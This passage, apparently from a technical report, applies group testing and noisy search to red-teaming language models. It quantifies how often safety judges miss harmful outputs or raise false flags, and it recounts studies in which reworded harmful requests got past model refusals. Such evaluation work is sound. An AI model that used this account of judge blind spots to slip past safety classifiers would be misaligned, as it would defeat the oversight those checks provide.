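These savings depend on random pools and on accepting some chance of a bad estimate. *Adaptive Group Testing Algorithms to Estimate the Number of Defectives* (2017) proved that estimating k without randomness, even to within a constant factor, takes on the order of k log(n/k) tests, about as many as finding every failing item.

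Counting the failing prompts exactly also takes many tests. Aldridge and colleagues describe a method that keeps dividing the list at random until each part appears to contain exactly one failing prompt. With ten failing prompts, it may need up to 440 tests to guarantee a 90% chance of the right count. *Optimal Randomized Group Testing Algorithm to Determine the Number of Defectives* (2020) reduced the best earlier number of tests by a factor of four, but even a quarter of 440 is 110. A tester who needs the exact number might as well find all ten prompts, which takes at most 120 tests and is certain to give the right count.

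For a tester with 60 tests, a rough estimate of k is enough. Someone who expected 40 failing prompts and used pools of 128 would still find between three and four on average, compared with 4.9 for pools of 512. Using more than a few tests to improve the estimate would cancel most of the gain.

### Average costs and hard caps

A fixed budget is a hard limit, but many of the test counts in group-testing papers are averages. The difference is largest when a tester tries prompts one at a time. Finding the first failure then takes 909 tests on average, but a tester who must stop after 909 has a 39% chance of finding nothing.

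Two-round pooling has a milder version of this problem. The nine-shuffle scheme for the running example takes 164 tests on average. The total varies, with a standard deviation of about nine tests, because the number of prompts left for the second round depends on how the failing prompts fall into pools. With a cap of 164, the tester would run out of tests slightly less than half the time, leaving some second-round prompts unchecked. A budget of 185 would reduce that risk to a few per cent.

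The theorems that guarantee a correct result in two or four rounds also give only the average number of tests, so a tester using those methods under a hard cap may run out of tests before finishing. Splitting is more predictable. With pools of 512, it finds all ten failing prompts in about 115 tests on average and never needs more than 120.

Wrong verdicts make the total number of tests less predictable, because the tester has to repeat some tests and cannot know in advance how many. In *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search*, Teo and Scarlett (2021) simulated a search for ten defective items among 500, where each test result had a 5% chance of being wrong. Their adaptive method needed significantly fewer tests on average than the best fixed designs they tried, but they warned that this advantage may shrink if each trial has a hard limit on tests. In a million runs of one version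 of the method, the standard deviation of the number of tests was small compared with the average but not negligible.

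## How many more tests are needed when verdicts are sometimes wrong?

If one verdict in twenty is wrong, identifying the ten failing prompts among 10,000 takes at least about 156 pooled tests, compared with 112 when every verdict is correct. The minimum rises to about 222 at an error rate of 11% and about 400 at 20%. Some methods come close to these minimums on long lists, but they rely on errors being independent. Plain binary splitting is not one of them, because a single wrong verdict can make its result wrong.

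### Four kinds of wrong verdict

A noise model gives the probability that a test is positive, given what is in the pool. Aldridge and colleagues define several, four of which resemble mistakes that a red-team judge might make. In the table, ℓ is the number of failing prompts in the pool.

| Noise model | Chance of a positive if ℓ = 0 | Chance of a positive if ℓ ≥ 1 | Similar judging mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
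| Symmetric | ρ | 1 − ρ | A careless judge errs equally often in both directions |
| Addition | φ | 1 | A strict judge flags some harmless outputs but never misses a violation |
| Z channel | 0 | 1 − θ | A lenient judge misses some violations but never flags a harmless output |
| Dilution | 0 | 1 − θ^ℓ | A judge may overlook each violation separately, so several are harder to miss than one |

For a judge, φ is the false-positive rate, and in the Z channel 1 − θ is the sensitivity. The Z channel and dilution models differ only when a pool contains more than one failing prompt. If θ is 0.3, a test misses a single failing prompt 30% of the time under either model. With three failing prompts in the pool, the miss rate is still 30% in the Z channel but only 2.7% under dilution. Real judges usually give both false positives and false negatives, at different rates, and a more general model allows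 for this. Most of the theory uses the symmetric model because it has only one parameter.

In all four models, the harmless prompts in a pool have no effect on the result. A failing prompt pooled with 511 harmless ones is as likely to cause a positive result as it is when tested alone. Researchers call this the "only defects matter" property, and many of the proofs depend on it.

Suppose instead that harmless prompts do affect the result, because a judge reads all the answers from a pool and objects only if at least 1% of them break the rule. One failing prompt in a pool of 32 makes up 3% of the pool, so the judge objects. In a pool of 512 it makes up only 0.2%, and the judge lets it pass. The large pools that save the most tests would be useless. Aldridge and colleagues cite examples by Furon in which harmless items affect the result and the number of bits learned per test falls toward zero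 as the list grows. Nothing guarantees that harmless prompts will leave the result unchanged when many prompts share a query.

### What an unreliable verdict is worth

The capacity of a communication channel is the largest number of bits per use that it can carry reliably. Here the channel's input is the true result of a pooled test, and its output is the judge's verdict, which is sometimes wrong. If the judge flips positive and negative results with the same probability ρ, the capacity is 1 − h(ρ) bits per test, where h is the entropy function used earlier to measure the information in a test.

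A version of the counting argument explains the formula. With T tests, about 2^(T·h(ρ)) different patterns of errors are likely enough to matter. Each possible set of failing prompts can therefore produce about that many strings of verdicts. Different sets still need different strings, and there are only 2^T strings in total, which leaves room for about 2^(T(1 − h(ρ))) sets, so

T ≥ log₂(n choose k) / (1 − h(ρ)).

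For the running example, the numerator is 111.1 bits.

| Error rate | Bits per verdict | Minimum number of tests, approximately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 112 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 156 |
| 11% | 0.50 | 222 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 400 |

When 50% of verdicts are wrong, they carry no information, and no number of tests is enough. The bound applies to both adaptive and fixed designs, but strictly only when testers want the chance of naming the wrong set to be close to zero. If they accept a 5% chance of that mistake, the minimum when 5% of verdicts are wrong falls from 156 tests to about 147.

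Fewer extra tests are needed when the judge errs in only one direction. The minimum is about 146 tests if the judge misses 10% of positive pools but never flags a negative one, or flags 10% of negative pools but never misses a positive one. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time in both directions, the minimum rises to about 209.

Missing verdicts require even fewer extra tests. Suppose a judge is unsure about 10% of tests and right about the rest. If the judge says when it is unsure, the tester repeats those tests, and the minimum is about 123 tests. If the judge has to guess, half the guesses are wrong, giving a 5% error rate. The minimum then rises to 156 because the tester doesn't know which verdicts to distrust. At least in this model, letting judges answer "can't tell" reduces the number of tests needed.

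### How one wrong verdict ruins a search

In the earlier pool of 16 prompts, numbers 11 and 14 fail. If the judge wrongly returns a positive on the first halving test, which covers the harmless prompts 1 to 8, the tester then looks for a failing prompt among those eight. Tests of 1–4, 5–6 and 7 correctly come back negative, so the tester wrongly concludes by elimination that prompt 8 fails. The tester never tests prompt 8 alone, and none of the later results contradict the mistake.

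A false negative can be worse than a false positive. If a pool of 512 contains a failing prompt and the judge misses it, the tester clears all 512 and never returns to them.

With a 5% error rate, the ten tests needed to find one failing prompt all give correct verdicts only 60% of the time. Finding all ten failing prompts takes about 115 tests on average, and the chance that every verdict is correct is about 0.3%.

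The obvious remedy is to repeat each test and take a majority vote. Teo and Scarlett give a standard rule for how many repeats are enough. To keep the chance of a wrong majority below δ, the tester needs at most

ln(1/δ) / D repeats (rounded up), where D = ½ ln(1/(4ρ(1 − ρ))).

To keep the chance of a wrong majority to at most 1%, the rule gives 6 repeats at a 5% error rate and 21 at a 20% error rate. An exact calculation shows that 3 and 13 repeats, respectively, are enough.

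The rule assumes that errors are independent across repeats, so it doesn't protect against persistent errors, which recur whenever the judge sees the same output.

Even when errors are independent, repeating every test is wasteful. Seven repeats of each test would reduce the chance of any wrong majority in a 115-test search to about 2%, but would take about 800 tests. Stopping each vote once four verdicts agree cuts this to about 480, which is still three times the minimum. Majority voting uses so many tests because it makes the result of every step nearly certain, including early results that later ones could have corrected.

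### Searching with probabilities instead of certainties

Noisy binary search avoids this by never ruling out any prompt completely. The tester keeps a probability for each prompt and updates all the probabilities after every verdict.

Suppose exactly one of eight prompts fails, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time. At first each prompt has a 12.5% chance of being the failing one. The tester then repeats three steps:

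1. Choose a pool that starts at prompt 1 and ends where its total probability is as close as possible to one half.
2. Test the pool. If the verdict is positive, multiply the probability of every prompt in the pool by 0.9 and of every other prompt by 0.1. If it is negative, do the reverse.
3. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 100%, and stop if one prompt has passed a chosen threshold, here 95%.

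In the run below, prompt 6 is the failing one and the first verdict is wrong. After that verdict, the probabilities of prompts 1 to 4 become 12.5% × 0.9 = 11.25%, and those of the others become 1.25%. The eight probabilities add up to 50%, so rescaling doubles them to 22.5% and 2.5%.

| Test | Pool | Verdict | 1–3 together | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
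| Start | – | – | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 1–4 | Positive (wrong) | 67.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 1–2 | Negative | 45.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 1–3 | Negative | 8.6% | 63.3% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 1–4 | Negative | 2.6% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 1–5 | Negative | 0.5% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
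| 6 | 1–6 | Positive | 1.0% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 68.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 7 | 1–5 | Negative | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 80.1% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 8 | 1–6 | Positive | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 95.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Plain halving would have tested the first three pools, or similar ones, and then named prompt 4. Noisy binary search also gives prompt 4 the highest probability at that point, but only 63%, so it keeps testing. The fourth test repeats the first pool and gets the opposite verdict, which exactly cancels the error in the first. The search takes eight tests instead of three, and most of the extra tests check the two or three most likely prompts.

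The idea comes from communication theory. As *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) recounts, Horstein used the same rule, splitting the probability in half, to send a number over a noisy channel when the sender can see what arrived. Jedynak and colleagues later proved that this rule is the best way to reduce the remaining uncertainty, measured by entropy.

Starting every pool at prompt 1 lets the method handle several failing prompts. A pool of prompts 1–5 should test positive exactly when the first failing prompt on the list is among those five, whatever comes after it, so the search always looks for the first failing prompt. However, the pools include many prompts that are almost certainly harmless, which is a problem if harmless prompts affect the result.

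The tester also has to know the error rate to choose the multipliers. Someone who uses 0.9 and 0.1 with a judge who is wrong 20% of the time will reach 95% too soon and name the wrong prompt more often than expected. Karp and Kleinberg studied a harder version of the problem, in which the chance of a positive varies along the list. According to *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023), their method changes the probabilities much less after each answer than the exact calculation would.

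Finding one item in a long list of n takes about log₂ n / (1 − h(ρ)) tests, plus some more to reach the desired confidence. Ben-Or and Hassidim published this result in 2008, but Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, found two flaws in the proof. The more serious was treating the answers in part of the list as independent, even though earlier answers had determined which questions fell there. Dereniowski and colleagues then proved a bound of the same form by a different method.

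*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) shows that any method needs about 2 ln(1/δ) / [(1 − 2ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)] extra tests on average to keep the chance of naming the wrong item below δ, where ρ is the error rate. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (2023) reports that this is also enough when the number of tests can vary. If every verdict were correct, ten tests would be enough to find the failing prompt among 1,000. With a 5% error rate, these formulas give about 14 tests to locate it and three or four more to be 99% sure of it.

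### Teo and Scarlett's algorithm

Teo and Scarlett replace the halving steps in Hwang's method with noisy binary search. The simplest of their three versions works as follows.

1. Split the list into k groups of n/k prompts, which makes ten groups of 1,000 in the running example.
2. Test each whole group several times and take the majority verdict.
3. In each positive group, use noisy binary search to find the first failing prompt. Record it, remove it from the group and return to step 2. Stop when every group has tested negative.

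If nothing goes wrong, the running example needs ten searches and 20 group checks, one for each failing prompt and one for each group once it is empty. A rough calculation for a 5% error rate, using searches that are 99% reliable and best-of-five votes that stop early, gives about 175 tests for the searches and 63 for the checks. The total is about 240, with roughly a 12% chance of at least one mistake. Splitting needs half as many tests with perfect verdicts and twice as many with seven-vote majorities.

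The most refined version adds a confirmation stage. It uses fewer tests for the group checks and searches, which makes them less reliable, then tests each prompt found this way individually several times. The tester accepts as failing the prompts with the most positive verdicts and retests the few doubtful ones. Failing prompts that the searches missed go back into the list, which the tester reshuffles into new groups. The tester doesn't need to know k in advance, because this version estimates the number of remaining failing prompts before each round.

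On long lists where failing prompts are rare, the average number of tests is at most about

k log₂(n/k) / (1 − h(ρ)) + k ln k / [(1 − 2ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/ρ)].

The first part is the number of tests needed to find the failing prompts, which is as low as the channel capacity allows. The second is the number needed to confirm them. All k confirmations have to be right, so each can have only about a 1/k chance of being wrong, which requires a number of repeats proportional to ln k for each prompt.

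In the running example at a 5% error rate, confirmation takes only about nine tests. Finding the prompts takes about 156, using the exact 111.1 bits instead of the approximation k log₂(n/k), for a total of about 164. The formula leaves out smaller terms that matter at this size, so a real search would need more. With 100 failing prompts, finding them would take about 1,120 tests, and confirmation would take about 174 more.

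Confirmation takes so few tests because the tester sets the bar close to 95% positive results instead of a simple majority. A failing prompt should test positive about 95% of the time and a harmless one about 5%, so a harmless prompt is very unlikely to reach that bar. Some failing prompts will also fall short, but retesting them adds few tests. A majority vote for every prompt would take about 28 tests instead of nine.

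### The method in simulation

In the 500-item simulation described earlier, Teo and Scarlett tested only the simplest version because the others have more settings to tune. For the group checks, they tried between 3 and 13 repeats and stopped each vote once the outcome was settled. For the searches, they used Karp and Kleinberg's method, which has weak theoretical guarantees but worked very well in practice.

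The competing methods were two of the best ways to interpret results from fixed random pools. When verdicts can be wrong, one negative pool no longer clears a prompt, so both methods weigh all the results together. Belief propagation repeatedly updates the probability that each item is defective, using the test results and the current probabilities of the other items in its pools. Linear programming looks for a small set of defective items that explains the results with few wrong verdicts. In a comparison on the same problem, Aldridge and colleagues found that belief propagation did best and linear programming did almost as well. Both did better when every item was in nearly the same number of pools.

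The adaptive method outperformed both whether the aim was to find the exact set or to get most of it right. When it made a mistake, it often missed just one defective item or reported one harmless item as defective. For comparison, the capacity bound for this problem is about 95 tests.

This is a favourable setting for the adaptive method. The simulated errors were independent, the error rate was the same for every pool, and there was no hard limit on tests. The experiment, which Teo and Scarlett call a proof of concept, used only one combination of list size, prevalence and error rate.

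### How close the methods are to the minimum

With perfect verdicts, adaptive testing can reach the counting bound on long lists whenever failing items are rare. It would be natural to expect the same of the capacity bound when verdicts are noisy. Scarlett (2018), in *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing*, proved that this is false for symmetric errors, because any method also needs at least about

k ln k / ln((1 − ρ)/ρ) tests.

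To see why, consider one failing prompt, A. A test helps show whether A fails only if A is the sole failing prompt in the pool, since any other pool containing A would be positive without it. Each test can help in this way with at most one failing prompt, so T tests include an average of at most T/k helpful tests per failing prompt. At a 5% error rate, each helpful test can shift the odds that A fails by a factor of at most 19. The tester could be misled about any of the k failing prompts, so 19^(T/k) has to be at least about k to make all such mistakes unlikely, and solving for T gives the bound. Scarlett's proof assumes that the tester doesn't know whether there are k failing items or k − 1, but he expects this makes no difference.

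For ten failing prompts, this bound is only about eight tests, far below the capacity bound of 156. On a list of 10,000 with a 5% error rate, it would exceed the capacity bound only if nearly half the prompts failed. It matters more in theory, because it shows that noise changes how the number of tests grows with the length of the list. With perfect verdicts, testing each of n items once always identifies every failing item. But if verdicts are noisy and a fixed share of the list fails, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to n ln n, because each item needs more repeats as the list gets longer.

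The number of tests also depends on whether the judge misses violations or raises false alarms. If it only misses violations, a single positive verdict on an individual prompt proves that the prompt fails. Scarlett showed that three rounds of testing can then reach the capacity bound on long lists, as long as k grows no faster than a power of n below 1. If the judge only raises false alarms, no number of positive verdicts proves that a prompt fails, and an extra bound of k ln k / ln(1/φ) tests applies. The two kinds of judge have the same capacity, but false alarms can require many more tests when many items fail. With ten failing prompts and a 10% error rate, the extra bound is only ten tests, so the difference is small for a red team with a short list of failures.

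In noisy binary search, testers must wait for each verdict before choosing the next pool, but other methods get similar results in a few rounds. Scarlett's two-round method draws up a list of k suspects and then corrects it, like the earlier plan, but tests each suspect several times instead of once. In the running example at a 5% error rate, the leading terms add up to about 183 tests. A third round for the doubtful suspects reduces this to about 164, the same as for the most refined version of noisy binary search.

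These figures assume a way of interpreting the first round's results that would take far too long to compute. A practical substitute requires about 44% more tests in that round. Aldridge and colleagues report that a later four-round method avoids these extra tests, at least on very long lists.

When failing items are sufficiently rare, even fixed random pools can reach the capacity bound in the limit, so adaptivity doesn't reduce the leading term in the number of tests. The simulation suggests that adaptivity can still help on lists of a few hundred or a few thousand prompts. For larger k, the best adaptive methods use more tests than the lower bounds require. In 2026, Aldridge and colleagues listed closing this gap as an open problem.

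## How often are real red-teaming verdicts wrong, and does asking again help?

In recent studies, model judges missed between 1% and 73% of the outputs that people considered harmful, and wrongly flagged between 0.6% and 38% of the rest. Asking the same judge again removes only the random part of this error. Most of the evidence on how much is random comes from mathematics, but in one small check on safety verdicts, a human reviewer disagreed with about a fifth of the verdicts that a judge had given five times out of five.

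### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a tester sends all 10,000 prompts in the running example to the target model one at a time, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate reads the outputs. On average, the judge flags nine of the ten failures, but also 1% of the 9,990 harmless outputs, or about 100. Of the about 109 flags, nine (8%) are real failures.

In general, if the prevalence is p, the sensitivity is S and the false-positive rate is φ, the share of flags that are real is

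pS / (pS + (1 − p)φ).

Better sensitivity hardly helps here, because a judge that caught all ten failures would still produce 100 false flags. For half the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one in 1,100 harmless outputs.

The same judge would look reliable on a benchmark where 5% of the prompts fail, because 83% of its flags would be correct. As developers fix the failures that testers find, failures become rarer and a growing share of the flags is false, even if the judge's accuracy stays the same. Pooling could ease this problem because about half of all well-sized pools contain a failure, but only if a judge can assess a pool as accurately as a single output.

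### Measured error rates of model judges

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automated judges on the same 1,040 responses that two Llama models gave to harmful requests under attack. One of the researchers labelled every response by a written criterion and counted 48 as harmful. The table covers the four judges for which the paper reports both misses and false flags. The last column applies their error rates to a prevalence of 0.1%.

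| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Real flags in the study | Real flags at 0.1% prevalence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | 94% | 2.0% | 69% | 4% |
| Refusal matching, which flags any response without a refusal phrase | 85% | 2.7% | 60% | 3% |
| HarmBench classifier, from a red-teaming benchmark | 56% | 0.6% | 82% | 9% |
| OpenAI Moderation, a content filter | 27% | 4.5% | 22% | 0.6% |

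The sensitivities are rough estimates because they are based on only 48 harmful responses. Llama Guard's could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 98%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows the base-rate effect in practice. Its audit found that almost all of a judge's flags on the 20 hardest-to-break prompts were false.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report much higher error rates in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. Their ensemble of model judges missed 16.4% of violations and flagged 37.9% of safe responses, although it was the best balanced of the ensembles they tried. They had tuned it to miss few violations, which tends to produce more false flags.

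These rates cannot hold for the benchmark as a whole. An ensemble that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of harmful ones must flag at least 37.9% of any mixture of the two, but the ensemble flagged only 18.65% of the responses to attacks. The responses Maple and colleagues used to measure the ensemble's errors were presumably harder to judge than most.

The same judge's error rates can also change with the system it is judging. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses (4.5%) from a system without memory of earlier interactions, and 112 of 678 (16.5%) when the system had that memory. It caught at least 95% of the unsafe responses in both cases. A tester who relies on a judge's error rates from someone else's evaluation may therefore underestimate the rate of false flags several-fold.

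### How far people agree

All these rates treat human labels as correct, but often only one person labels each response. Maple and colleagues had nine reviewers label 40 responses, found a high agreement score of 0.88 on the final verdict, and then gave each remaining response to a single reviewer.

Agreement between raters varies widely from study to study. The usual measure is kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.84 in *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that handle sound and video. It averaged 0.31 in *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, where raters disagreed on 143 of 525 responses. A fifth rater then labelled 57 of those harmful and 86 safe.

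Annotators can agree on most labels and still differ in strictness. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two annotators agreed on 92.6% of their labels, but one marked 161 items as harmful and the other only 103. Kappa was 0.66, because most items were plainly safe and even careless annotators would agree on those.

When two annotators give opposite verdicts, one of them is wrong, so annotators who disagree on 7.4% of items have an average error rate of at least 3.7%. The true rate could be higher, because both can be wrong when they agree. Even 3.7% is high for a search in which one output in a thousand breaks the rule, although the rate may be lower on a random set of outputs, because more of them would probably be plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

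### How 312 apparent failures became 19

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) checked whether Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 behave as their developers' safety documents describe. The researchers started with 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark, covering self-harm, violence and bias. A program varied the wording, for example by paraphrasing a request or swapping one social group for another, and they kept 1,836 variants.

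Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. Three safety classifiers (WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and GuardReasoner) labelled each response as a refusal or as compliance by majority vote. A variant counted as a candidate failure if the model complied with it but had refused the original request. There were 312 candidates, 126 for Claude and 186 for GPT-5.5.

Three researchers then reviewed every candidate independently. They first asked whether the variant still had the harmful intent of the original. If the answer was yes or unclear, they also asked whether the model had really complied. They discussed disagreements and used the majority verdict.

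| Result of the review | Candidates |
| --- | --- |
| The variant had lost its harmful intent | 159 |
| The response did not really comply | 94 |
| The reviewers were unsure or had no majority | 40 |
| Confirmed failure | 19 |

Only 6% of the candidates were confirmed as real failures. The reviewers agreed moderately with each other (kappa 0.56), but even if all 40 unresolved cases were real failures, the share would be 19%.

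The classifiers were clearly wrong about the 94 responses that didn't comply. The 159 variants that had lost their harmful intent were harmless questions, so the model did nothing wrong by answering them, and the classifiers may have been right that it complied. Judging compliance more accurately would not remove these cases, because the fault is in the test itself.

Such faults were also more common among the candidates the search found. In a random sample of 150 variants, 134 (89%) had kept their harmful intent, compared with 88 of the 312 candidates (28%). Even if most prompts in a random sample are sound, a tester cannot assume the same of the prompts that seem to succeed.

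The totals also fit the base-rate calculation. Across the two models, 3,417 variants came from requests that the model had originally refused. The classifiers flagged 9% of these and the reviewers confirmed 0.6%.

### The floor under majority voting

The rule for repeating tests in the previous section assumed that each verdict errs independently. Suppose instead that a judge always gets a share b of outputs wrong, and errs at random on each of the others with probability ε, which is below one half. Let M be the chance that most of an odd number of independent verdicts are wrong. The majority is then wrong on a share

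b + (1 − b)M

of outputs. More repeats bring M towards zero but do nothing to b, so persistent error sets a floor that no number of votes can get below.

The next table applies this to the judge with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate. The middle row assumes that half of the errors of each kind are persistent.

| Type of error | One verdict | Best of three | Best of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
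| All random | 9 real, 100 false | 9.7 real, 3 false | 9.9 real, 0.1 false |
| Half persistent | 9 real, 100 false | 9.4 real, 51 false | 9.5 real, 50 false |
| All persistent | 9 real, 100 false | 9 real, 100 false | 9 real, 100 false |

If the errors are random, taking three verdicts per output nearly solves the problem. If half of them are persistent, most flags are still false after three verdicts, and asking more times helps little.

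Real errors can be partly random and partly persistent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives each output its own probability of a positive verdict. If the judge gets an output wrong more than half the time, majority voting makes the error more likely. With enough votes, the majority is almost always wrong about an output that the judge misjudges 60% of the time.

The confirmation stage in Teo and Scarlett's algorithm tests each suspect several times, but it also fails to catch persistent errors. If the judge always flags a particular harmless output, every retest wrongly confirms the prompt as a failing input, unless the target model gives a different response.

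### Evidence that errors persist

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on safety verdicts. An automated grader judged each response five times. A human annotator, who could not see the grader's verdicts, labelled 80 of the responses that had received five matching verdicts and disagreed with the grader on 17. If the grader had made random errors 20% of the time, only about one unanimous verdict in a thousand would have been wrong.

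The sample is small and had one annotator, who called more responses harmful than the grader did, so some of the 17 cases may reflect a difference in standards. Still, the annotator agreed with the grader only 56% of the time on the 341 responses where the five judgments were split, compared with 79% where they were unanimous. Repeated judgments can therefore show which outputs are doubtful, even when they can't settle whether those outputs are harmful.

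*MTMCS-Bench* (2026) ran a safety judge three times on identical outputs and got nearly the same average scores each time. This doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because a judge that repeated the same errors would also produce stable averages.

Iyengar's dataset is much larger but comes from mathematics and science. Eight model judges had assessed a Llama model's answers to 500 mathematics problems and 646 difficult science questions, with 100 answers to each. Iyengar simulated repeated judging by picking one of the eight judges at random for each verdict and taking the majority verdict. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a false flag in red-teaming.

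On the mathematics problems, voting over nine verdicts instead of using one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Voting lowered precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, on 61% of the problems because it increased false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, although average precision barely changed. On the science questions, voting cut false acceptances by a quarter and improved precision on 86% of them.

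Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured whether errors cluster when one checker assesses several answers to the same problem. A small Qwen model answered each of 24,998 mathematics problems eight times, and rule-based programs compared its answers with the reference solutions. The correlation between errors within a group of eight was 0.53. A standard formula converts a correlation r among m verdicts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

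m / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For Xin's groups this gives 8/4.71, or 1.7. The closest parallel in red-teaming would be eight responses to the same request, since Xin did not have the same answer judged twice. A rule-based checker would return the same verdict every time, so repeating it would add nothing. The correlation may partly reflect how hard each problem was. Xin also calculated it without using the human labels collected for another part of the study.

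Both studies cover tasks with known answers, so applying their findings to safety verdicts is an inference. The check of unanimous verdicts and the clustering of false flags on particular prompts both suggest that safety verdicts behave the same way.

### What a different judge can fix

A different judge can correct errors that only the first one makes. In the running example, if a second judge had the same error rates but made independent mistakes, requiring both to flag an output would leave about eight real flags and one false flag. If the second judge shared half of the first judge's false flags, about 50 would remain. Either way, requiring both would miss more failures than using the first judge alone.

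Judges from different companies share many of their mistakes, at least on some tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between their errors was 0.39, so by the formula above they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas we would expect fewer than one such question if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

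*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found something similar for safety verdicts. People labelled 6,642 outputs that one judge had flagged, and considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. Four other judges were then close to chance accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. The first judge had already removed the easy refusals, so the harmless outputs left were ones it had wrongly flagged, and the other judges struggled with those too. The result therefore does not show that judges do this badly on ordinary outputs.

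Other evidence is more favourable. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, the majority verdict of five models matched the human consensus on 92.2% of 500 responses. The researchers attributed only 13% of the disagreements about harmfulness to plain model errors, and most of the rest to borderline severity or cultural context.

A panel also needs a voting rule. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges from different companies agreed. This guards against one lenient or strict judge, which mattered because individual judges called between 20.0% and 66.5% of the same 6,840 attempts harmful.

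The opposite rule is to act on a single objection. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* that majority voting barely helped models find errors in proofs, while rejecting a proof if any check found a flaw worked much better. In red-teaming, flagging an output if any of five independent verdicts is positive would catch nearly every failure that the judge misses at random, but it would also raise the number of false flags in the running example from 100 to about 490.

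### What a sharper rubric can fix

Some persistent errors come from what a judge has been told to look for. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses in Wan and colleagues' comparison were responses to requests for misinformation. It also flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Asking it again would fix neither problem, whereas a judge with suitable instructions might avoid both. A GPT-4o prompt that stated its criteria and asked for a yes-or-no answer agreed best with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81, but the prompts differed in other ways too, so the criteria may not fully explain the result.

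The failure rate also depends on the cutoff for counting a failure. When another judge rated harm from 1 to 5, the same ratings gave a failure rate of 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted and 1.3% if only scores of 5 did.

Making a rubric longer or more precise can introduce new problems. The four judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reacted about as strongly to cosmetic changes in a policy's wording as to real changes in its meaning. Different verdicts may therefore not be better ones, so a tester who rewrites a rubric needs to check it against labelled examples. A rubric also can't supply missing knowledge. Wan and colleagues noticed that a reviewer without the relevant expertise may be unable to tell whether code would work or a historical claim is false.

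### What human confirmation can and cannot fix

Human review is the most effective way to remove false flags, and it is practical once the judge has discarded most of the outputs. In the running example, a person reads about 109 outputs instead of 10,000. If the reviewer upholds 90% of the real flags and 5% of the false ones, about eight real and five false flags remain. A second reviewer could remove most of the five false flags, unless both reviewers misread the rule in the same way.

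Reviewing only the flagged outputs cannot recover any failure that the judge missed. With a sensitivity of 90%, the judge misses one of the ten failing prompts, which is then among about 9,890 unflagged outputs. A person who reads 300 of those at random has a 3% chance of finding it. Moshood and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also applies to *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Both studies can show how many flags were false but not how many failures went unflagged.

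Disagreement between judges is a better guide to missed failures. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, all eight judges passed 918 of the 1,040 responses, all eight flagged 10, and they split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 harmful responses. A person who read every response flagged by at least one judge would have read 122 and found at least 39 of the harmful ones, but would have missed any that all eight judges passed.

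## What if the same input fails only some of the time?

A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The theorems so far don't cover this case, because they assume that a failing input always fails. This section therefore gives each prompt a failure probability p, the chance that one sampled response breaks the target model's rule. If p is 1%, a tester needs to send the prompt 299 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

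This probability also depends on the model's "temperature", which developers can raise or lower to make its choice of tokens more or less random. At the lowest setting, the model always picks the most likely token, so a given prompt nearly always passes or nearly always fails. But testing at that setting covers only one of the many responses that users might get.

If each response to an input fails independently with probability p, the chance that N responses all pass is (1 − p)^N. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure therefore requires ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) responses, rounded up, which is about 3/p when p is small.

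| Failure probability | Responses needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

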